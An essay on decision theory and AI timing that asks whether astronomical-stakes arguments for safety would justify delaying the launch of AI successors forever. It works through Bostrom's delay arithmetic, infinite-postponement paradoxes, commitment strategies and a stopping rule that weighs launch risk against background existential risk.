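# Do astronomical-stakes arguments for caution imply never building AI successors?

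## How a small cut in extinction risk can outweigh a long delay

Astronomical-stakes arguments start from the premise that if intelligent life from Earth survives, it could last for millions or billions of years, spread to other stars, and create far more value than is at stake in the present. On that premise, even a small cut in the chance of losing this future is worth a long delay. For artificial intelligence, this means holding back systems powerful enough to take over from humanity until someone has made them safer. But safety work can presumably always remove a little more risk, which raises the question of whether a civilisation that accepts this reasoning would ever build such systems.

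*AI successors* are AI systems that would take over humanity's leading role in shaping the long-term future, whether or not humans survive alongside them. People might hand over that role on purpose or lose it against their will. Some people would welcome this. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favour replacing the human race with AIs.

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroys most of what it could have achieved. Human extinction is the obvious case, but an existential catastrophe can also happen while humans survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI with bad goals that seizes control, creates a nearly worthless future and keeps some humans around, much as humans keep giant pandas.

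For simplicity, we treat AI successors as arriving at a single moment, the *launch*, though real transitions may be gradual. Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same simplification in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and expects its lessons to carry over to messier cases. The *launch risk*, p(t), is the probability that a launch at time t fails catastrophically.

How bad a failure would be depends on whose good counts. On the *impersonal view*, the good of all possible future beings counts, so a future that never happens is a loss even though nobody exists to miss it. On the *person-affecting view*, only the interests of particular people count, here mainly those now alive. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to them, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

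### Lives lost per second

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper about technological progress in general. He began with what is lost when humanity delays settling the surrounding galaxies. Stars are already burning, and their energy goes unused. An advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives, so each year of delay means lives that never happen.

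Bostrom estimated the loss from delay using the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can host minds, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ human lives at a time. A century's delay would lose that many lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. His lower estimate doesn't assume that computers can host minds. It places ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

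Bostrom accepted these numbers but argued that they favor caution over haste. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add more lives than almost any charity could hope to save, but those lives are a tiny share of the whole future. A billion years contain about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so a one-second delay loses about one part in 3 × 10¹⁶ of a billion-year future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last only years or decades, so almost any effect on *whether* settlement happens outweighs an effect on *when*. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and told utilitarians to make risk reduction their first, second, third and fourth priority.

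The population estimates are very rough, but the conclusion barely depends on them. If the supercluster can hold only a millionth as many people, the losses from a year's delay and from extinction both shrink a millionfold, so the ratio between them stays the same. The population figures matter because they make the future large compared with the present, and much more modest assumptions also do that. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) leave out space settlement and assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is still 10¹⁴, over 10,000 times the number alive today. On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one in two million, which they think an asteroid-deflection system might do this century,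 is worth 50 million lives.

### Where the 10 million years come from

Bostrom printed no working for his figure, but simple arithmetic reproduces it. Suppose that the future can last T years, that it yields value at a steady rate once settlement begins, and that some outside clock, such as the burning out of the stars, fixes when it ends. Going ahead now with a risk p of failure gives an expected (1 − p) × T good years. Waiting d years, and lowering the risk by an amount Δ in the meantime, gives (1 − p + Δ) × (T − d). The two options are equally good when

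d = T × Δ / (1 − p + Δ).

If T is a billion years and waiting removes a 1% risk entirely, the denominator is 1 and d is 10 million years. The same one-point cut is worth a longer delay when the starting risk is higher. A cut from 10% to 9% is worth about 11 million years, and a cut from 50% to 49% almost 20 million, because the delay loses years only if humanity survives, so the expected loss is smaller when survival is less likely.

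The exchange rate increases with T. The philosopher Toby Ord gives three possible values of T in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*: about a million years if humanity lasts as long as a typical species, roughly a billion if it lasts as long as Earth stays habitable, and at least a thousand times longer if people move to other stars. The table adds a thousand-year future for comparison and uses the simple version of the rule, d = T × Δ.

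| Length of the future | Longest delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point | Longest delay worth accepting to cut risk by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | about 9 hours |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 year |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1,000 years |
| 1 trillion years | 10 billion years | 1 million years |

Ord explains why the rate climbs this way. A delay replaces some years at the final level of value with the same number at today's level, and this loss is the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. Preventing a catastrophe saves the entire future, so its value grows in proportion to T.

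In Ord's framework, the loss from delay also depends on whether something outside humanity's control sets the time limit. Suppose instead that humanity's own activities bring about its end, say through a dangerous technology that arrives a set time after some earlier breakthrough. A delay would then push back the end along with everything else, so no good years would be lost. Bostrom's time limit is astronomical, and cosmologists can estimate the yearly loss it implies.

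### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument assumes that value adds up across lives, though Bostrom needed only some significant part of the good to keep growing with the number of good lives. Many people will hesitate even at that. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, and few would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That reluctance suggests a ceiling on how good a future can be. A low ceiling would shrink the gap in value between the future and the present, and so give more weight to what people now alive lose by waiting. It would not make delay any worse in cosmic terms, since a civilisation that starts late reaches the ceiling anyway.

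The argument also depends heavily on not discounting the future. If a planner values each year 1% less than the year before, an endless future is worth only about a hundred years at full value, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies roughly one year of delay instead of 10 million. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but the 10-million-year figure holds only at rates near a billionth per year. The case for so low a rate is moral. Greaves and colleagues ask whether one should spare one person from torture in ten years' time or two people in a hundred years' time, and it is hard to see why the later date should make their pain matter less. Bostrom noted that if an action could affect infinitely many people, utilitarians who refuse all discounting may be unable to calculate its value, but he set that possibility aside.

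Another premise is that the civilisation at the end of the delay is as good as the one that would have gone ahead sooner. Values could drift over ten million years, and the institutions that enforce the wait could do lasting damage. Even slight damage can outweigh the reduction in risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by engineered disease from 1% to zero but make every later age 5% worse. Humanity would expect 95% of the full value of the future with this government and 99% without it, so anyone who looked only at the risk of catastrophe would pick the worse option.

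In practice, the argument depends most on the premise that delay reduces risk at all. The arithmetic shows how long a delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point, but not whether waiting would achieve that cut. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks it mostly would not, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through wide use and not through pauses. Barnett also objects that AI systems that destroyed humanity might settle the galaxies themselves, in which case the whole future would not be lost. Barnett would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Bostrom's figure for a one-point cut is a million times longer than that ten-year delay. They differ this much because they count different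 things as losses, so better forecasts of AI risk would not resolve the disagreement.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the conclusion changes on the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the galaxies settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He called this a very large disaster, but of the same order as poverty or disease, so preventing it would not displace every other cause. If advanced technology might arrive in time to extend present lives enormously, people would lose far more through extinction, but they would also lose those extra years if development were so slow that they died of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to weigh speed against safety, a tradeoff Bostrom models in detail in his 2026 paper.

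### The same argument, a year later

The 2003 argument compares one cut in risk with one delay, but a civilisation deciding when to launch AI successors faces that comparison repeatedly. Each year it can launch at the current risk, or wait and launch at a slightly lower one. With a billion-year future, the formula above favours waiting another year whenever that year lowers the launch risk by more than about one part in a billion. After that year, the time spent waiting can't be recovered, and the civilisation faces the same choice with a somewhat smaller p(t). If safety research is still making any progress, the answer will usually be to wait again. Each decision to wait looks reasonable, but the worry is that the civilisation will keep waiting and never launch.

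That worry conflates three results with very different implications. For at least the first few centuries, they look the same from outside, because in each one a careful civilisation keeps declining to launch.

*No best date exists.* Suppose that launch risk starts at 10% and halves every century without ever reaching zero, and that waiting has no downside. A launch succeeds with probability 95% after one century and 97.5% after two, and any later date is better still. A civilisation that always chooses the better date therefore never launches, and never gets the future it was waiting for.

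*The best launch date is finite but remote.* If the risk falls as before but each year of waiting loses a billionth of the future, the gain from waiting another century shrinks until it no longer covers the loss. The best time to launch is then after about 1,900 years, when the launch risk is roughly one in seven million. That is a very long wait by political standards, but far shorter than Bostrom's 10 million years, which is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point cut in risk could justify. A civilisation that can achieve the same cut sooner has no reason to wait that long. Waiting also can't remove more risk than there was to begin with, so with a starting risk of 10% and a billion-year future, no delay beyond 100 million years could be worthwhile.

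Suppose the risk of launching AI successors can't be reduced below 10%, however long people work on it, and humanity could achieve 95% of the value of a successful launch without AI successors. Never launching is then better than launching at any date.

Public positions can be hard to place among these. Bostrom points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, call for a treaty of unlimited duration against building it, yet seem to favour building it eventually. He presumes they would want a very long delay first. An open-ended ban is compatible both with building it in the distant future and with never building it.

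Bostrom's 2003 paper supports a delay only if it makes eventual space colonization more likely. He wanted to maximise safety, which he defined as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". Repeated delays that never end in settlement would reduce that probability to zero. A permanent refusal to build AI successors could still fit his aim if humanity can settle the galaxies without them.

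## Why repeated reasons to wait can mean waiting forever

If waiting has no downside and safety work keeps reducing the risk, there is no best launch date, because a later one is always better. In the example where the launch risk, p(t), starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of success, 1 − p(t), keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it.

Repeatedly switching to a better option is usually a good way to find the best one, but here it leads to the worst, which is never launching. If only AI successors could achieve the value at stake, never launching achieves none of it, so "never" can't be treated as the last and safest launch date. In mathematical terms, the value of a launch date has a least upper bound of 1 that no date reaches, and the value drops from almost 1 to 0 at infinity.

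### Wine, the devil and the charitable trust

Philosophers and economists identified this pattern decades ago in other settings. In the simplest example, from 1983, the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that keeps improving forever (Futility Closet, *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Every evening, its owner has a reason to wait because the wine will be better later, but an owner who waits every evening never tastes it.

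In Edward Gracely's 1988 version, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells, the devil offers a woman in hell a single game of chance. If she wins, she goes to heaven, and if she loses, she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, and higher every day after that. By the end of a year it is about 99.73%, and waiting one more day adds only seven chances in a million while bringing another day of torment. But if heaven is infinitely good, even a seven-in-a-million chance of it is infinitely valuable, and no finite torment can outweigh it.

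Gracely's puzzle is the classic puzzle closest to an astronomical-stakes argument, because the prize is so large that the loss from waiting seems not to matter. The resemblance is imperfect because an astronomically large future can still be finite, in which case losing a fixed share of it every year does matter.

If the prisoner values each day even slightly less than the one before, there can be a definite best day to play instead of a reason to wait forever. Marginal Revolution's *Choice theory and the devil* (2003) presents a variant in which the devil tosses one coin on the first day, two on the second and so on, and a single head frees the prisoner. The blog Agoraphilia (2003) calculated the best day to play in this variant. If each day is worth 99% of the previous one, the prisoner should play on day 6. At 99.9% the best day is day 9, and at 99.99% it is day 13. The economist Tyler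 Cowen had guessed that the wait would be very long and possibly infinite. Gracely's own odds improve more slowly, but even with those odds, the best day at 99.99% is about day 100.

*When to terminate a charitable trust?* (Landesman, 1995) raised the problem for philanthropists. In the version given in *Paradoxes from A to Z* (Clark, 2012), a donor's trust will spend its money on fighting famine and poverty when it ends, and until then the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. If the world lasts forever, closing the trust on any date helps fewer people than closing it later, but never closing it helps nobody.

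A whole economy can face the same problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, studied a planner who divides output between consumption and investment and adds up the welfare of all future years. If the planner gives later years more weight than earlier ones, perhaps because more people will be alive then, it is always better to put off consumption a little longer. In the limit the economy saves everything and consumes nothing, which Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". He found that zero was the lowest discount rate at which his model had a best plan. The problem depends on the endless horizon, as a discussant pointed out in the same volume, since a planner with a final year would at least know when to stop saving.

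### How reasonable steps add up to ruin

Someone in these stories seems to be making a mistake, but it is hard to say at which step. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, look for the mistake in a case they call "Trumped". Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers two further days in Heaven for one further day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening and Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days God owes him in Heaven keeps growing.

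Trump's mistake, on their diagnosis, is to ignore what he will do about later offers. Days in Heaven are worth earning only if he will eventually stop earning them. The yearly decision about AI successors can go wrong in the same way. Comparing a launch now with a slightly safer launch next year assumes that somebody will launch next year or later. If every later generation will also wait, then waiting now achieves nothing, and launching at a 10% risk is far better. Each generation may have decent grounds for expecting a later one to launch, but if the wait never ends, all of those expectations are false.

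Perfect foresight would not solve the problem. Suppose a civilisation can predict its own choices and foresees launching in year 500. Launching then is right only if it would otherwise never launch. But if it reached year 501 and still faced an endless wait, launching then would also be right, and slightly safer, so it should have waited the extra year. It also cannot correctly predict that it will never launch, because then it should launch today. No complete forecast of its choices makes every one of them the best available at the time.

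Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which looking ahead doesn't help, because each step is right whatever happens at the others. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 as well gives her more apple and doesn't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, so she may as well have the extra apple. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

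If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, the error is to infer that the right selection must contain every piece that is worth taking on its own. That inference works when there are finitely many selections, because at least one of them must be best, and adding a worthwhile piece would improve any selection that lacks it. The inference fails with infinitely many selections because there may be no best one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not always require people to take an option that is better whatever else they do.

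If Eve decides piece by piece, and no choice influences later ones, they accept the much harsher conclusion that she is rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an endless row of advisors in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, and so should recommend taking piece 37. Successive generations deciding about AI are in a somewhat better position, since any of them can end the sequence by launching.

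Arntzenius and colleagues disagree with the many people who will want to call the sequence of choices irrational even though no single choice is. They reject such global norms of rationality because people only make particular decisions at particular times, so a norm that applied to the whole sequence and to none of its steps could not move anyone to act differently. On their view, Eve suffers because she can't commit herself in advance, which is not a failure of reason.

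In *Against Optimality*, Pollock takes nearly the opposite position. He holds that people should choose between plans, and that an action is rational when it belongs to a rationally chosen plan. For example, someone might have a ton of gold and a ton of silver to move in a one-ton truck. The best single trip might be to carry both and risk damaging the springs, but a plan of two trips could be better still. On this view, a civilisation can criticise its four-hundredth postponement because no sensible plan contained it. But the approach doesn't identify a best launch date, because Pollock thinks the idea of an optimal plan isn't well defined outside toy problems.

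The disagreement over whether endless postponement is irrational or merely disastrous has little effect on what a civilisation should do. In both cases, the way to avoid postponing forever is to set a launch date in advance and keep to it.

### Committing to a date

If Eve can bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no others, she gets plenty of apple and stays in the Garden. Merely intending to stop there would not work, because after the millionth piece she would see that one more would be better, and nothing would stop her from taking it. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his values. Eve needs to bind herself even though her values never change and she always reasons correctly.

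Wine drinkers face a milder version of this problem. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the columnists Dorothy Gaiter and John Brecher started an annual "Open That Bottle Night" in 2000 for people who were saving a bottle for a special occasion that never came. It is held on the last Saturday in February, whether or not a better evening might come later.

For AI successors, a commitment of this kind would give up very little safety. In the same example, the launch risk falls to about one in 10,000 after a thousand years, so no later date could raise the chance of success by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Arntzenius and colleagues offer "pick a large number" as rough guidance when there is a ceiling on how good the outcome can be, and the chance of success can't exceed 100%. They think one can only rank the options when there is no ceiling. For example, if someone may choose any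 finite lifespan and each extra year is worth as much as the last, a longer lifespan is always better, and none is long enough to be nearly optimal.

The commitment also has to be very reliable. If Eve keeps even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, and these chances are independent, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. In the launch case, such lapses would prevent an endless wait, because a single launch ends it. If every generation had the same small independent chance of launching, the probability of waiting forever would be zero. But the launch would come at a random time, possibly far too early. Whether laws or treaties could hold a civilisation to a chosen date is a political question.

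Binding oneself to a future decision has a drawback even when it works, because it also blocks changes of mind that one would endorse. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who cares only about people alive at the time of each decision. In 2017 he invests his money, which doubles every 50 years or so, and legally binds himself to spend it in 2067, when about half of the people alive in 2017 will still be living. By 2067 he also cares about everyone born since, wants to invest for longer on their behalf, and resents the contract. A civilisation that fixed a launch date a thousand years ahead could have a better reason for regret, since safety research might have gone worse than anyone expected. It would do better to commit to launching once the risk had fallen to a set level, rather than on a set date.

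### Settling for a good enough date

Any such level will be somewhat arbitrary if waiting has no downside. Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, without claiming that it is the best. In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguishes satisficers from optimisers by their *stopping rules*, which determine when they stop searching or, here, waiting. A satisficer stops because what she has is good enough. An optimiser may stop because the expected gain from continuing no longer outweighs the downsides. If waiting has no downside and always helps a little, that condition is never met, so only the satisficer ever stops.

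Clark recommends satisficing for the charitable trust. The fund grows faster than famine and poverty, so it will one day be large enough to end both, which gives the trustees a natural point to stop waiting. This is not the first acceptable date, since they could have done a great deal of good much earlier, but closing the trust once it can achieve its purpose is easy to defend. As *The philanthropist’s paradox* points out, that answer fails if the cost of solving the world's problems grows faster than the fund.

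There is no equivalent moment for AI successors, because the launch risk in this example never reaches zero. Astronomical stakes also make it uncomfortable to call any remaining risk acceptable. After a thousand years, waiting another century would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Under Greaves and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁴ expected future people, that reduction is worth about five billion lives. If waiting the extra century really has no downside, launching sooner seems gravely wrong.

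The trouble with this objection is that it applies to every possible launch date. A civilisation can avoid it only by never launching, and then it loses all the lives it was trying to protect. So if delay does no harm, the most anyone can reasonably ask for is a good enough date. There may be a best date if delay does some harm, and then there is no need to accept one that is only good enough.

Small losses are easy to overlook, however. The philosopher Warren Quinn described the result in his puzzle of the self-torturer (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. At the high settings he is in agony and would gladly give back his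 whole fortune to return to zero. The puzzle involves no infinite quantities, and stopping at some settings is plainly better than going on to the end. Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though the next step will look as harmless as the earlier ones.

A civilisation could make the self-torturer's mistake when deciding whether to keep waiting. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future, nobody will notice the loss in any given year, but over a hundred million years the losses add up to nearly 10%. The self-torturer has only his sensations to go by and can't feel the difference a single step makes, whereas a civilisation can calculate the total loss. If it rounds the yearly loss down to zero instead, it will wrongly reason as though it faced the devil's offer.

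### When to sell a growing company

Some arguments seem to justify waiting forever only because they leave out a downside of waiting. *An optimal stopping paradox*, a forum post, describes a company whose value grows steadily, reaching βt after t years. The company may also fail at any moment, leaving the owner with nothing. The probability that it survives for t years is e^(−αt), where α is the yearly rate of failure. The post claims that the owner faces the same problem at every moment, with the same growth ahead and the same danger, so an owner who decides to wait at the start will decide to wait every time and never sell.

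The owner has more to lose each year, even though the growth and the danger stay the same. Suppose the company gains $1 million in value each year and has a 5% chance of failing each year. After one year, waiting for another million puts only $1 million at risk, so the expected loss is about $50,000. After 20 years, the company is worth $20 million, and the expected loss from waiting another year is about $1 million, which cancels the growth. After 30 years, the expected loss is about $1.5 million, which is more than the company gains in a year, so the owner should already have sold.

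Judged from the start, a sale at time T brings in βT × e^(−αT) on average. Its slope, β(1 − αT) × e^(−αT), is positive before T = 1/α and negative afterwards, so the best time to sell is 1/α. With a failure rate of 5% a year, that is 20 years.

Selling at the chosen date would be in the owner's interests, although the post rejects this solution on the ground that it would not be. If the company has survived for t years, waiting s years longer brings in β(t + s) × e^(−αs) on average, which rises only while t + s is less than 1/α. An owner who reconsiders at year 5 or year 15 therefore still finds that year 20 is best, and at year 20 any further wait lowers the expected proceeds, so he doesn't need to bind himself to the date in advance.

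The post's reasoning would be right for a company that grew by a constant percentage, because the owner would face the same proportional gain and the same proportional risk at every moment. If growth were faster than the failure rate, waiting longer would always be better and there would be no best date to sell, much as with Landesman's trust. If growth were slower, the owner should sell at once.

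The probability of a successful launch can't grow steadily forever as the company does, let alone by a constant percentage, because it can't exceed 1. A civilisation that starts with a 10% launch risk can at most raise its chance of success from 90% to 100%, however long it works. If each year of delay also loses a fixed share of the future, the losses eventually outgrow that gain, which is why a loss of only a billionth a year still gave a best launch date after about 1,900 years.

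A smaller fixed loss from waiting would push the best date to build further away, but there would still be a best date. For waiting to remain worthwhile forever, the loss would have to shrink towards zero along with the gains in safety. It may not shrink, because each year of waiting could carry the same chance that war or disease destroys the civilisation.

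## When danger from other causes makes further waiting a loss

Decision-makers can often calculate when to stop waiting once they count the danger that something else will destroy civilisation before they launch. To do so, they compare the safety gained by waiting with the danger endured in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits this comparison to Binder (2021) and to Bostrom's 2026 paper.

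In Binder's model, the only goal is to maximise the chance of a successful launch. A successful launch secures the whole future, and every other outcome has no value. Civilisation can fail by being destroyed before it launches, or by launching unsuccessfully.

### The stopping rule

The *background risk*, r, is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from other causes while humanity waits. If r stays constant, civilisation survives for t years with probability e^(−rt). It then launches successfully with probability 1 − p(t), so its overall chance of success is

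e^(−rt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion r each year. It raises the second by the yearly fall in p(t) divided by 1 − p(t). Waiting therefore pays only while

(yearly fall in p(t)) / (1 − p(t)) > r.

Suppose safety research reduces the launch risk continuously at a yearly rate γ, so that p(t) falls by γ × p(t) a year. The two sides are then equal when γp / (1 − p) = r, which rearranges to

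p = r / (r + γ).

A civilisation should launch when the launch risk has fallen to this level, or immediately if it is already lower.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the optimal time to launch under the rule is after about 30 years, when the launch risk is about 1%. The overall chance of success is then 96%, compared with 80% for launching today. Waiting until year 99 would make the launch almost perfectly safe, but the chance of success would be only 91% because civilisation could destroy itself during the wait. If the background risk is instead one in a million a year, the optimal wait is about 99 years, by which time the launch risk is about 0.001%.

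The initial launch risk does not affect the level at which to launch, only how long civilisation takes to reach it. Doubling the initial risk adds seven years at this rate of progress. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so the 10% rate is only an illustration.

Like the owner of the growing company, a civilisation that follows this rule doesn't need to commit to a date in advance, because later generations with the same aims and information will choose the same date.

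Different groups may disagree about the launch date, though, because they face different dangers. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies, and cares mainly about its own survival, would launch after about eight years, when the launch risk is 9%. That is 22 years too early for humanity as a whole, which faces a background risk of 0.1%. Sharing a new safety technique could do harm if it persuaded such a government to launch at a risk of 8% when it would otherwise have waited for decades.

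### How large the background risk is

The risk from natural disasters is the easiest to estimate, because humans have a long record of surviving them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit. Based on the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, they think the true yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

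Only survivors can look back on their own record, which might make the past seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this bias and found that it could seriously distort their limits only if scientific observers took an almost fixed time to evolve, which they consider implausible. *Extinction of the human species*, a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites another reason for caution, the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the long record can't show how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

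Human-made dangers have no comparable record, and estimates of their risk are mostly judgement. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at one in six, but more than half of that comes from AI, which must be left out of r to avoid double counting. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies into a risk of about 8% a century. Adding nuclear war and environmental damage gives about 0.09% a year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set today's risk at 0.1% a year to match a much-cited figure from Stern (2007).

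Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave lower numbers. Hadshar and the Institute report that the median forecasts of the tournament's "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, were a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Subtracting the AI figure and spreading the rest over the years to 2100 leaves about 0.008% a year from other causes. The experts' median was 6% from all causes, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI specialists among them gave 3% for AI, which leaves about 0.04% a year. Both remainders are rough, because subtracting medians isn't strictly valid.

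The table applies the stopping rule to each estimate, again with a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year.

| Estimate of background risk | Yearly risk | Launch risk at the best date | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure used by Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| Ord's estimates, without AI | 0.09% | 0.9% | 31 years |
| Tournament experts, without AI | 0.04% | 0.4% | 39 years |
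| Superforecasters, without AI | 0.008% | 0.08% | 55 years |
| Natural limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 98 years |

A background risk of one in a million fits a world where the only threats to humanity are natural, and 0.1% fits the more pessimistic views of human-made danger. Today's risk is probably somewhere between the two. The superforecasters' figure may be too low, because the tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000 and so left out permanent collapses with more survivors. Their forecasts also predate a 2024 warning from leading biologists about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

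More discussion may not resolve the disagreement about the size of these risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the tournament barely changed the estimates of either the specialists or the generalists. On engineered disease, Ord's estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. This disagreement has a much smaller effect on the length of the wait, which depends on the logarithm of the background risk. The highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by a factor of nearly 900, but the waits differ by a factor of only about three.

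AI can still add to the background risk if dangerous systems are already in use. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating existing models, which continues during a pause, from the danger of advancing to stronger ones, which stops. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each AI company at, for example, 1% a month. If existing models posed that much danger, under the stopping rule it would be best to launch at once, even at a launch risk of 50%. Switching those models off would be much better, but the rule covers only when to launch.

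### Why no constant danger can justify waiting forever

If the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, a civilisation that never launches will eventually be destroyed. Its chance of success is zero, so any launch with some chance of working is better. This answers the worry that safety can always improve a little more.

Background risk limits how long it could make sense to wait, however well safety research goes. If the background risk is r per year, a launch t years from now can't succeed with a probability above e^(−rt), because civilisation has to survive until then. If launching now carries a 20% risk, it has an 80% chance of success. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, e^(−rt) falls below 80% after 223 years, so no longer wait could be worthwhile, even if it made the launch perfectly safe. With a background risk of one in a million a year, the limit is 223,000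 years.

If AI successors would destroy civilisation with probability 99% and no amount of research could change this, waiting would gain nothing. By the same reasoning, Binder's model then recommends launching today, a much less comfortable conclusion.

Most people would surely refuse. They would be trying to keep the years a civilisation would have without launching, which the model values at zero. At a background risk of one in a million a year, that is a million years on average. Counting those years wouldn't necessarily reverse the answer. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth ten million years in expectation, so someone who simply adds up good years would still launch. The recommendation depends more on the assumptions that a successful launch would end the background risk and that nothing else would.

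### If the danger continues after launch

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that astronomical-stakes arguments depend heavily on the danger eventually ending. Suppose every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would add just one century to that expectation, because the same risk returns in the next.

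In this model, cutting the present century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth about five years of human life. Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years for a cut of the same size assumes that the danger doesn't keep returning. Thorstad concludes that high estimates of existential risk can weaken the case for making its prevention the top priority, though people often cite them to support that case.

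Growth in the value of each century may not be enough to give risk reduction astronomical value. If value grows quadratically, so that the hundredth century from now is 10,000 times as valuable as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth less than five present centuries. The cut can be worth far more under the *time of perils* hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period even with the cut.

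Binder's model includes a version of this hypothesis in which a successful launch ends the danger. Thorstad mentions that AI could end the danger but sets the possibility aside. That outcome is far from guaranteed, because AI successors with good goals might still fight one another or invent new weapons.

Civilisation should wait longer if AI successors would remove only part of the background risk. Suppose that a successful launch halves this risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, and that a year before launch is as good as a year after it. Civilisation should then wait about 37 years instead of 30, until the launch risk is about 0.5%. If AI successors would neither reduce the danger nor improve life, there would be no reason to launch them.

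### If the danger would pass anyway

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that economic growth could end the time of perils. They argue that a civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if its total risk over all future time is finite, which requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough. If technology stopped advancing today, the yearly risk would stay at its present level and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

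Economic growth may bring safety because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to a richer society, which also has more to lose. It should therefore be willing to give up more consumption for safety, by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. "Existential Risk and Growth" presents a model in which the yearly risk first rises as new technologies appear, then falls as spending on safety catches up. This pattern is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. In the paper's main simulation, the yearly risk starts at today's 0.1% and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

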